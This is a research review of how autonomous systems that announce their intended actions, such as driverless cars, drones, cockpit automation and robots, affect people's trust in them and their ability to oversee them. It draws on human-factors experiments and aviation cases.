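# How Announcing Intended Actions Affects Trust in and Oversight of Autonomous Systems

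## What does it mean for a system to announce its intended actions?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. Some of these systems announce what they are about to do. A driverless car shows pedestrians that it will pull away, an autopilot draws the next stretch of its route on a map, and an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) lists the files it is about to change. Designers add such messages partly to win people's trust and partly to help them stop mistakes, but a message that serves one aim can harm the other.

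An announcement is a message or display that comes before an action and describes what the system is about to do. For example, a drone inspecting a radio mast might display "Turning left around the mast in ten seconds" on its operator's tablet. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the drone, whether or not that person also steers it. A plan disclosure is an announcement that covers several steps and comes before the first of them. The drone would make a plan disclosure if it showed the operator, before take-off, that it would fly left around the mast, go up to the antenna, take three photographs and return to the field.

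An announcement describes an action that the system has not yet taken and will carry out itself. Other messages on a drone operator's tablet can look similar. "Turning left" is a status report, and the drone is already moving by the time the operator reads it. "Turned left because a crane blocked the right side" is an explanation, which may help the operator judge the next flight but comes too late for this one. "Suggest turning left" is a recommendation, which the operator can carry out or ignore.

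In real machines, announcements of intended actions are hard to separate from other signals. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on robots that signal their movements and extracted 172 separate signals from them. The review found that "robot motion intent" had no clear definition and that researchers studied much the same thing under several other names. Besides signals of the motion itself, such as a projected path, it counted signals that draw a person's attention, ask the person for help, or show the robot's state. A coloured light strip that shows whether a robot is active belongs to the last group. People use the strip to predict movement, but the prediction is their own, so an unexpected movement does not make the signal a false announcement. Some people who read these signals are not supervising the robot. The review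 sorted readers into collaborators, observers, coworkers and bystanders, and it found that oversight was one of the main goals, alongside collaboration and sharing a space.

### Why pilots wanted to know what came next

Much of the thinking about announcements goes back to airliners, where computers could fly large parts of a route by the 1980s. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, how they had got into that situation, and what it would do next, and researchers still repeat these questions. A status report covers what the system is doing now, an explanation covers the why and the how, and only an announcement covers what the system will do next.

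*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". It uses the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The surprise usually starts when a pilot enters a command that suits a different mode, or when the system changes mode by itself, following its internal logic and sensor readings. From then on, the crew is wrong about what the aircraft will do. Crews seldom discovered this from their displays. They noticed when the aircraft failed to begin descending or level off where it should have, by which time there might be little time to recover.

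According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Announcements address the weak feedback and may also make up for some of the gaps in understanding. Training has not closed these gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected behaviours of aircraft automation (*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*), and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the scenarios. A pilot who cannot explain why the aircraft did something would struggle to predict it, and would need a display to show it in advance.

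The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, show how dangerous it can be when a system doesn't announce its actions, and also show the limits of the case for announcements. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues traced what a pilot would have experienced. Pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer motor if the autopilot was pushing the nose down, but not if MCAS was, because the design disabled the relevant switch while MCAS was active. The pilot had no sure way to tell which system was pushing the nose down and so could not predict what pulling back would do, although the engineers who designed the logic could have predicted it perfectly.

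The crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, did not know that MCAS existed and had no indication that retracting the flaps had armed it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a prominent display of the active mode could have exposed the problem, as could better alerts or education. But they also say the confusion began before MCAS activated. At take-off, a faulty sensor set off a continuous stall warning that shook the captain's controls, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings followed within seconds. Another message would have had to compete with these warnings for the crew's attention. The crew of the second flight also crashed, even though they had supposedly learned about MCAS beforehand.

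### Trust is an attitude, oversight is something people do

*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act without checking it or taking over. People tend to rely on what they trust, but trust and reliance don't always go together. The drone's operator might trust it completely and still fly one turn by hand for practice, or distrust it and let it fly while they answer the phone.

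Trust should match how well the system performs in the situation at hand, and trust that does is called calibrated. Overtrust is more trust than that performance warrants, and distrust is less. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. They also want trust to be specific. If the drone handles solid masts well and thin cables badly, an operator who trusts it equally near both is miscalibrated, even if that level of trust would be about right for the average flight.

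An announcement gives the operator something to trust. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists "explication of intention" among the grounds of trust in a machine, beside reliability and understandability. Each time the drone turns left after announcing a left turn, the operator collects a small piece of evidence that it is predictable. Predictable is not the same as competent, though. A drone that always does what it announces can still announce a bad turn. (Whether people's trust does rise in experiments is a separate question, and the answer is mixed enough to need its own treatment.)

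Oversight means noticing that an action is or will be wrong, and stopping or correcting it in time. Sheridan divides the supervision of automation into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience; oversight in this narrower sense covers monitoring, diagnosing and intervening. It depends on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An announcement gives the operator much of the information about what will happen next, but much less about what it means. For example, the operator can be certain that the drone will turn left without knowing that a steel cable hangs there.

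A hypothetical example shows how trust can rise while oversight gets worse. The drone makes 1,000 turns in a season, ten of which would end in a collision without intervention. Without announcements, the operator is never quite sure what the drone will do next, so they watch the camera picture before every turn and stop eight of the ten collisions. With announcements, after a few hundred turns that went as announced, the operator's trust rating on a questionnaire rises from four to six out of seven, and they watch only half of the turns. Even if ten seconds' notice let them prevent every collision on the turns they watched, they would stop about five instead of eight. The drone flies no better than before, so its performance doesn't justify the extra trust.

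The general relation is a simple product:

share of bad actions stopped = share watched × share of those recognised as bad × share of those stopped in time

Announcements can improve the second and third terms while lowering the first. In the example, recognition rose from 80% to 100%, so the operator could have watched as few as 80% of the turns and still done no worse than without announcements. Announcements could also raise the first term, since a message on a tablet may prompt a daydreaming operator to look up. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to run experiments that measure trust and oversight separately.

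### How researchers measure trust and oversight

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures in use, most of them questionnaires. The most common are questions that researchers write for their own study, often a single item asking how much the person trusts the system. These are quick, but they make results hard to compare. Among questionnaires with a cited source, the most common is a twelve-item checklist in which people rate, for instance, how reliable or how deceptive a system seems. This checklist is biased towards positive answers.

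Other measures record what people do, such as how often they take over control, double-check the system's work, or leave the system alone. Kohn and colleagues warn that these counts do not perfectly match the questionnaire results and that factors other than trust affect them. For example, a busy person may leave a system alone because they have no attention to spare.

Takeovers are also hard to interpret. If the drone's operator takes the controls during a good turn, that looks like distrust, but doing so just before a collision is proper oversight. A count of takeovers includes both, so researchers studying oversight need to know which actions were wrong, usually because they planted the errors, and then count how many people missed. Missed errors are the most direct measure of the three, and a questionnaire is a poor substitute. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman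 in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. This is the opposite of what most people would guess, although the scale measures a general attitude to automation, not trust in one particular machine.

### Information, veto and consent

Depending on the system, an operator who receives an announcement may be able to choose a different action, approve the proposed one, or stop it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation that researchers have used ever since. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it over for execution. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or proposes an action, which the person may reject. At level 5 the computer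 selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At levels 8 to 10 the report is optional, so the computer may act without informing anyone.

When a system announces actions it will carry out itself, the announcements therefore fall mostly around the middle of the scale. At level 5, consent, the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, veto, it acts unless a person objects within a set time. The scale has no clear step for a person who learns of the action in advance but has no say in it, such as a walker on the footpath who hears the drone's warning tone.

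| Power | What the tablet offers | If the operator does nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Notice of the left turn, no button | The drone turns | Between 6 and 7 |
| Veto | Notice of the left turn, ten seconds to press "stop" | The drone turns | 6 |
| Consent | Notice of the left turn, a "go" button | The drone hovers and waits | 5 |

If the operator is away, a system that needs consent waits, using some battery, while a system that acts unless vetoed goes ahead as if the operator had agreed. The better arrangement for a given task depends on the stakes and on how much time and attention the operator has.

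A user may also have a veto but too little time to use it. Sheridan and Verplank's wording was "plenty of time", and ten seconds is plenty for someone who is already looking at the camera picture with a thumb over the button. But someone who needs three seconds to pick up the tablet, five to find the cable in the picture and four to be sure of it will know about the crash in advance and still be too late to prevent it. Woods and Sarter make a related complaint about the emergency option in many systems, which is to switch off the automation and do everything by hand. A user may see exactly what is wrong with the machine's solution but be unable to correct it without taking over the entire task, often when the situation is already getting worse.

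### Two ways an announcement can fail

Suppose the drone announces a left turn, turns left, and hits the cable. The announcement was accurate, but the drone followed a flawed plan, which is one that would do harm or miss the goal if the system carried it out as announced. Now suppose the left side is clear, and the drone announces a left turn but turns right. This is a deviation, an action that differs from the one the system announced or people expected. A deviation need not be harmful. If the drone detects the cable at the last moment and swings right to avoid it, it deviates from a flawed plan and prevents a collision, though the sudden move may startle the operator.

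An operator can check for a flawed plan as soon as the announcement appears, by comparing it with the actual situation. Checking for a deviation has to wait until the drone begins to move, because the operator must compare its action with the announcement. An operator who reads every message carefully and then looks away is well placed to catch flawed plans but will miss deviations.

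## Does announcing an action make people trust the system more?

Announcing an action usually increases trust modestly, provided the message comes before the action. The main evidence comes from two experiments, one with a simulated driverless car and one with a cooking game. Both measured trust by questionnaire. In both, the machine followed a reasonable plan and did what it had announced, so neither experiment covers cases where the plan is flawed or the machine departs from it.

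### Before the action or after it

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator built around a Nissan saloon. The car drove itself, and the researchers told participants that it could do so safely, that they didn't have to watch the road, and that they could not take the wheel once the automation was on. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive the car made three unexpected but reasonable moves, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police car.

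The four drives differed in their spoken messages. One had none. On another, a recorded voice gave the reason and the action seven seconds before the car acted ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On a third, a similar message came within a second after the action ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the fourth, the voice gave the reason and the proposed action, and seven seconds later the car asked for approval. If the driver refused, the car did not act. The fourth drive therefore required the driver's consent, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

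After each drive, participants rated their trust, how much they liked the car (which the paper calls preference), their anxiety and their mental workload. At the end, they ranked the four drives by trust. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least this large if the messages had no effect.

| Measure | Overall test | Which drives differed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | F(3, 93) = 4.81, p = 0.008 | Message before: higher than no message (p = 0.013), message after (p = 0.018) and approval (p = 0.04) |
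| Trust ranking | χ²(3) = 49.46, p < 0.001 | Message before and approval: both above no message and message after (all p < 0.001), with no clear difference between them (p = 0.308) |
| Preference | F(3, 93) = 3.66, p = 0.027 | Message before: higher than no message (p = 0.013) and approval (p = 0.031) |
| Workload | F(3, 93) = 2.23, p = 0.09 | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | F(3, 93) = 0.53, p = 0.666 | No significant difference |

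Explaining an action did not by itself raise trust. Du and colleagues found that average trust ratings for the drives with a message, whether before or after the action, did not differ from ratings for the silent drive (p = 0.482). The early and late messages carried much the same information, so the early one's advantage seems to come from its timing. Timing would also explain earlier results that looked contradictory. In 2017 Forster and colleagues found higher trust in a car that spoke before acting, while in 2018 Körber and colleagues found no significant rise when the explanation followed a request to take over.

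The type of message accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings left after removing stable differences between people (partial eta squared, calculated from the F value), which is not a large effect. The average rating across all four drives was already 5.6 out of 7. The preference result adds little independent support, because preference and trust ratings were closely correlated (0.78) and people may have treated them as the same question.

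The design also has a weakness, because each type of message came with a different set of events. The car slowed down, rerouted and stopped on the drive with early messages, but changed lanes twice and rerouted on the drive with late ones. If passengers dislike sudden lane changes, the manoeuvres could explain some of the difference in trust.

Late explanations can still be useful after a system has done something to break trust, which the car in Du's simulator never did. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people worked with a robot that broke their trust, and half of them then received an explanation. Trust fell sharply and then began to recover in both groups, but by the end of the session it was higher among those who had received the explanation (p = 0.026).

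### Why asking for approval did not help

The approval drive scored lower than the early message on both trust and preference. Du and colleagues had expected it to score highest, since it gave people the same information plus a say in what happened. Participants also rated the car as less intelligent when it asked for permission (p = 0.041), perhaps because they took the question as a sign that it could not decide by itself. Having to judge each situation may also have been a burden, though the difference in workload was not significant.

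Approval did better in the rankings, where it came out level with the early message and well above the other two drives. Du and colleagues suggest that participants' own idea of trust may differ from the one the questionnaire measured. The wording may also matter, because participants rated the car's competence and dependability but ranked the four ways of giving information, shown side by side, by how much each made them trust the car. Someone might reasonably like the idea of a car that asks for approval first and still think this particular car seems a bit slow.

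Participants knew the car was safe and every proposal was sensible, so the right to refuse had no practical value during the experiment and could only add to their effort. The result therefore doesn't show that consent is a bad design.

### More trust, same score

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) recruited 60 people online to play a version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to complete as many recipes as they can. Each person played 50 games of 50 seconds each, with a program running a simple planning algorithm as the other cook. Half of the players saw only the kitchen, and the other half also saw the program's intentions at three levels.

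The levels come from a model by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, which *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) explains in detail. A distal intention is the overall goal, such as making a soup with two onions and a tomato. A proximal intention fits that goal to the present situation, for example by fetching the next onion from the dispenser on the left. A motor intention specifies the movement itself, such as two steps left and one up. Players in the second group saw all three together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

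Players who saw the intentions trusted the program more (W = 574.5, p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (W = 590.5, p = 0.019). They also tended to find the teamwork more fluent, but this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). A fourth scale, on the quality of the working relationship, showed no effect. If you picked one player at random from each group, the one who saw the intentions would give the higher trust rating about 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which check only for an increase. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056 for trust, so that result is fairly fragile on its own.

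Scores did not improve (F = 0.815, p = 0.370). Players who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys (F = 4.151, p = 0.046), but they performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency. It could also be an early sign of people leaving more to the machine, although a large shift would have reduced the number of useful actions.

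It is doubtful that the extra trust was deserved, because the program was equally good in both groups and the display raised its perceived contribution more than its real one. Across all players, those who gave the program more credit tended to score lower, and Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that acting alone worked better than trying to coordinate in this game. If so, the announcements moved people's trust in the wrong direction.

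The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", goes further than the experiment, which couldn't compare the two because it didn't vary how well the program played. *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans’ Trust towards an Artificial Agent* varied both how well the agent performed and what the 253 participants heard about the agent beforehand. Trust depended on the agent's performance rather than its reputation. A reputation is not an announcement, but the result suggests that what people are told matters less once they can see for themselves that one partner is better than another.

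More recent studies of robots mostly point the same way as the cooking game:

- In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people worked with four versions of a robot partner that gave increasing amounts of spoken or written support. Average trust rose with the amount of support, but so did the disagreement between participants. The support was broader than announcements, so it's unclear how much of the rise they would produce alone.
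- In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people and a robot jointly controlled its movement towards a goal. People gave less input when a screen showed the robot's current estimate of their goal, and those who took part in person preferred having the screen. Here giving less input makes sense, because a person who can see that the robot has the right goal has no reason to correct it.
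- Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had people hand objects to a robot that signalled its intentions visually, and found better coordination. Their main result concerns coordination, not trust. It does show that announcements can improve joint work when the task depends on two partners meeting at the right place and time, which the cooking game apparently did not require often enough.

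### What could cause the rise in trust?

Du and colleagues based their predictions on uncertainty reduction theory, which communication researchers developed to explain how strangers get to know each other. The theory holds that people seek information when they can't determine what another person will do, and that their trust rises as this uncertainty falls. It implies that any explanation from a car should help, that one given before the car acts should help more, and that letting the driver refuse the action should help most. The trust ratings supported only the prediction about timing.

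The theory could still be right if the uncertainty that matters is about the next few seconds, since a message that arrives after a lane change cannot reduce it. But this explanation was added after the results were known, and it fits slightly poorly with the anxiety ratings. If early warnings spared people a fright, we would expect those ratings to fall. They did not, though they averaged only 2.6 out of 7 and so had little room to fall.

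Le Guillou and colleagues give a different account. They argue that knowing a partner's intentions lets people predict its actions, and that this supports both cooperation and trust. On this account, people can compare an announcement with what the system does next, and each match increases their trust.

The two accounts differ in when trust should rise. A drone operator could rate trust right after reading "Turning left in ten seconds" and again after the turn. If lower uncertainty raises trust, much of the rise should appear in the first rating. If confirmation raises it, the rise should appear only in the second rating and grow over many turns. Neither experiment took ratings at those moments. Du and colleagues asked after three events and Le Guillou and colleagues after fifty games, when both processes could already have raised trust.

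Another problem is that one of the seven trust questions in Du's study was about how well people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. A car that announces its moves is almost by definition easier to predict, so its trust score can rise even if nobody thinks it drives better. The paper combines the questions into one score, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from that question.

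People might also trust a machine more because they feel consulted. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because asking people for approval did not raise trust more than telling them, and the players in the cooking game had no power over the other cook. But people can feel in control without having any. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised an automated system that displayed the word "AVOID" and an arrow before it steered around an obstacle. The display increased their sense of control and their acceptance of the system, even though the system had made the decision. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that such feelings can be illusory and that inducing them raises ethical questions, but they think the benefits may include keeping operators engaged. Neither Du nor Le Guillou measured the sense of control, so it remains a possible cause in both studies.

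Finally, a message can be evidence of competence. "Emergency vehicle approaching" shows the passenger that the car has detected the police car behind it. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people, participants rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. Evidence of competence can't fully explain Du's results, because a late message also shows that the car has noticed the obstacle, and late messages did not raise trust.

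### Stating good motives

Some messages describe a machine's motive instead of its next action. Researchers call this stated social intent. A security robot might carry the message that its purpose is to protect visitors, without indicating whether it will let a particular visitor through the gate. The difference matters for trust because people can check an announced action within seconds but may never be able to check a motive.

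The case for stating motives comes from research on human teams. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that people trust teammates who show that they share the team's goals, since a teammate might otherwise slack off or pursue their own interests. They expect the same to apply to machines.

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. Viewers were told different things about the robot's intent, and its reliability also varied. Both stated intent and reliability affected how trustworthy the robot seemed. Reliability also affected trust, which the study defined as the intention to make oneself vulnerable to the robot. A good stated motive apparently improved people's opinion of the robot more than their willingness to take a risk with it.

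A follow-up with 340 participants, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), did find an effect on trust. People trusted a security robot more when its description gave it benevolent motives than when it gave self-protective ones. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on it, which makes sense because the motives of a machine that only follows orders have little effect on what it does. Because the study compared the two motives only with each other, the result could mean either that benevolence raised trust or that people trusted an armed robot less when it prioritized protecting itself.

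*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) compared a friendly robot that emphasised its limitations with a capable one that emphasised its intentions, and tested whether people would help the robot when it needed help. Stating limitations made people more willing to help, but stating intentions did not. The robots also differed in personality, which may have affected the result, but the study suggests that confidently stating what a machine intends to do won't always win people over.

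### Does the effect last beyond one session?

The two main experiments don't establish whether announcing an action makes people trust the system more. Participants spent about an hour on Du's four drives or Le Guillou's fifty games, and neither team invited them back.

Announcing an action can't add much trust when people already trust the system. Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 drivers make the same commute on five consecutive days, with automation available for part of the route. The drivers trusted the car from the start, handed over control when they could, and used their own devices.

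Trust also grows with experience alone. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 drivers rated their trust before and after each of five drives. Their trust was higher just before the fourth drive than just before the first (p = 0.002, d = 0.93, a large effect). It tended to rise slightly during each drive and fall slightly between drives, until a system failure on the fifth drive lowered it.

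This makes it hard to interpret studies of displays in which trust rises. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed driving videos to 50 people twice a day for three days, with graphics of what the car had detected and what it predicted. Trust rose over the three days, but familiarity may explain some of the increase. The graphics also showed how the car interpreted the traffic rather than announcing its own next move.

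Suppose drone operators who get announcements initially rate their trust at five out of seven and reach six after a week, while operators without them start at four and also reach six. The announcements would then have sped up a rise in trust that was going to happen anyway, and researchers who ran only a one-hour experiment would have mistaken the early gap for a lasting one. If the second group levelled off at five, the difference would be permanent. Distinguishing these cases requires a group with announcements, a group without them, and at least several days of use.

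## What should an announcement say?

An announcement can state the action, the reason for it, the result the system predicts, and how uncertain the system is. The inspection drone's tablet could show only "Turning left around the mast". It could also add that a crane blocks the right side, that the drone should reach the antenna in forty seconds, and that its camera may miss thin cables in this light. Of these additions, reasons have the most experimental support. Predictions have helped in some tasks, and statements of uncertainty have had mixed effects. Every addition takes time to read or hear.

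### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested actions and reasons separately on 64 university students in a driving simulator. Each student spent about half an hour driving a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard "Car is braking" about a second before it braked. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing. The researchers had told the students that the alerts signalled automatic action, so "Obstacle ahead" worked as an announcement even though it didn't mention braking.

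Drivers who heard only the action strayed over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times per drive. Those who heard both the action and the reason strayed least often, an average of 1.06 times. Among drivers who didn't hear the action, hearing the reason made no difference to how often they strayed.

This result is less solid than the gap between the averages suggests. Koo and colleagues looked at six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and the messages affected only this one. The F value for the effect (6.92) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above the 0.01 the paper reports. A standard correction for testing six measures would require a p-value below about 0.008.

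After the drive, the students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. Koo and colleagues conclude that the combined message, which went with the safest driving, also produced the worst feelings, and they describe the drivers who heard it as anxious. Drivers felt best when the message left out the action.

However, the published scores contradict the paper's description of the scale. The paper describes an average of three ten-point ratings, reversed so that higher scores mean better feelings, yet it gives 15.57 for the worst feelings and 11.75 for the best. Both numbers are too high for such an average, and they are in the wrong order. They would make sense if the researchers had added the three ratings without reversing them, but that is a guess. The paper's stated conclusion is probably right, but the scores cannot be used as published.

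Drivers who heard a reason, whether or not the car announced its action, also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (p < 0.05). The paper treats these ratings as a sign of trust, though seeming dominant does not clearly count in a car's favour.

### Does hearing only the action make drivers passive?

Koo and colleagues think that drivers who hear "Car is braking" assume the car is in charge and feel no need to react. They think these drivers then become passive about steering too, even though the car never controlled it. The paper's other explanation is that drivers who know that the car is braking but not why wonder about the cause and so understand the situation less well.

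Each explanation fits only part of the results. If the words "Car is braking" make drivers passive, the combined message should have done so too, since it contains the same words, but the drivers who heard it stayed on the road best. If drivers strayed because they didn't know why the car was braking, the silent group should also have done badly, because they got no explanation either. Perhaps drivers wonder about the reason when they hear the announcement, but not when the car simply brakes. The experiment didn't measure how responsible drivers felt or where they looked. An eye tracker could help distinguish the two explanations, since a passive driver would look at the road less and a puzzled one would search it for the obstacle.

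The anxiety may also have come from the timing. Like Koo's combined message, Du and colleagues' early message gave both the reason and the action, but it did not make passengers more anxious. Those passengers had seven seconds to take it in and did not have to steer. Koo's drivers had about one second to process a longer sentence while controlling the car and approaching an obstacle.

Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason when safety is critical, and only the reason otherwise. Giving only the reason works if people already know what the system will do. "Obstacle ahead" is enough if the car always responds by braking. If the drone's tablet showed only "Crane on the right", the operator couldn't tell whether the drone would turn left, climb or stop.

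### The three levels of the transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a more general scheme for deciding what a system should display. The model, usually shortened to SAT, sets out the information about a machine that would support each of the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.

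| Level | What the display covers | What the drone's tablet would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed actions | "Heading for the antenna. Turning left around the mast in ten seconds." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "A crane blocks the right side." |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success, and any uncertainty | "Should reach the antenna in forty seconds with sixty percent battery. Thin cables may not show up in this light." |

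Level 1 includes both the current state and the next action, so a display can meet part of it by showing the current state without announcing anything. Level 3 covers predictions and uncertainty together, but most of the experiments add uncertainty separately.

Each level of awareness in Endsley's theory builds on the one below, but the levels of the SAT model are separate kinds of information, so a display may skip one. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. The drone's operator could then read "Turning left, antenna in forty seconds" and skip the part about the crane. This is plausible, but it was still untested in 2017, as Bhaskara pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department.

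The model is meant to help people calibrate their trust, and it does not predict that fuller displays will raise trust. Chen and colleagues say that people should trust an unreliable system less once they can see its weaknesses. By that standard, a rise in average trust is a success only if the system deserved it.

### Adding reasons and predictions

Army researchers tested the levels on a simulated robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students watch the robot move across a map and answer questions about it. They split the students into three groups of fifteen:

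- The first group saw only the state of the robot's battery, mechanics, communications and perception.
- The second also saw zones that could help or harm the robot, such as difficult terrain or enemy shelling, which explained why its resources changed.
- The third saw all of this, plus the robot's expected state at the end of the route and an indication of which zones were uncertain.

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, from 57.2 to 60.7 on an eleven-question scale. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 with the basic display and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the fullest one. The difference between these changes was just significant (p = 0.045), but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant. The group with the fullest display already had the highest trust before it watched the robot, and it finished almost level with the group that saw reasons without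 predictions. On a different trust questionnaire, the display had no significant effect on how trust changed (p = 0.677). Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is best treated as a pilot.

Comprehension hardly differed between the three groups, which scored 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions that all of them could fairly answer. Workload didn't differ significantly either. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, twelve people with the fullest display named the icons for the robot's current state, and none named the icons for its predicted state.

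Predictions did better in a later experiment, which Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) described in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. Each participant watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot on four different displays. The displays showed basic information, then added the robot's main reason for acting, then its predictions, and finally its uncertainty. A later review of the research programme, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives the main results:

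- With predictions on the display, people could better say what the robot would do next than with either of the simpler displays.
- They also understood the robot's reasoning better than when they saw the reason without the predictions.
- They trusted the robot more than with either simpler display. The display accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in trust.
- Workload did not differ between the displays.
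- Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons, possibly because a reason such as "saving time" means little until people can see how much time the robot expects to save. The gain may also be partly due to chance. Bhaskara describes a 2016 report by the same team in which comprehension was clearly better with predictions than with reasons alone, but not clearly better than with the basic display. Reasons alone therefore did not measurably improve people's understanding of the robot's reasoning.

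The same laboratory also studied software that recommends plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues asked people to choose between two plans for deploying unmanned vehicles. The software recommended one of them and was wrong in three missions out of eight. These were recommendations more than announcements, since people could pick the other plan, but their content varied in the same way. One display gave the basic plan, a second added the reasoning, and a third also added uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, people trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, and neither workload nor decision time changed. People also made better use of the recommendations when they saw the reasoning, but judging whether fuller content helps them reject bad plans requires a closer look at how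 they handled the software's errors.

### Admitting uncertainty

Showing uncertainty has had more mixed results than giving reasons or predictions. In Mercado's experiment, trust was clearly higher than with the basic display only when uncertainty was included. In the squad-robot experiment, adding uncertainty made no significant difference to trust. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, found that transparency overall improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust. Earlier work by Helldin and colleagues, summarised in the 2018 review, found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and target classification, but slowed decisions and raised reported workload.

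These studies presented different kinds of information. Mercado's display included statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which show the operator what to check. Stowers and colleagues' display also gave the assumption the software had made to get around the uncertainty, for example that a search would find a missing man quickly. Assumptions also matter when people review AI agents' plans. A percentage or a label such as "somewhat confident" shows the operator how likely the advice is to be wrong, but not where the mistake might be.

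The largest of these experiments, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), tested labels of this kind. In it, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw a label with each piece of advice, and had learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. When the label was "somewhat confident", students disagreed with the advice more often, took longer and reported more effort, which shows that they paid attention to the labels. But they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, and the effects cancelled out.

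Part of the reason is that the label never changes the best choice. Someone choosing between two options with nothing else to go on should follow the advice whether it is 90% or 60% likely to be right, so the label is useful only for telling people when to check more carefully. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about icing that was right only 25% of the time when confidence was low. Those pilots could do better by going against low-confidence advice, and the ones who saw the confidence level were less likely to make an error by following the system.

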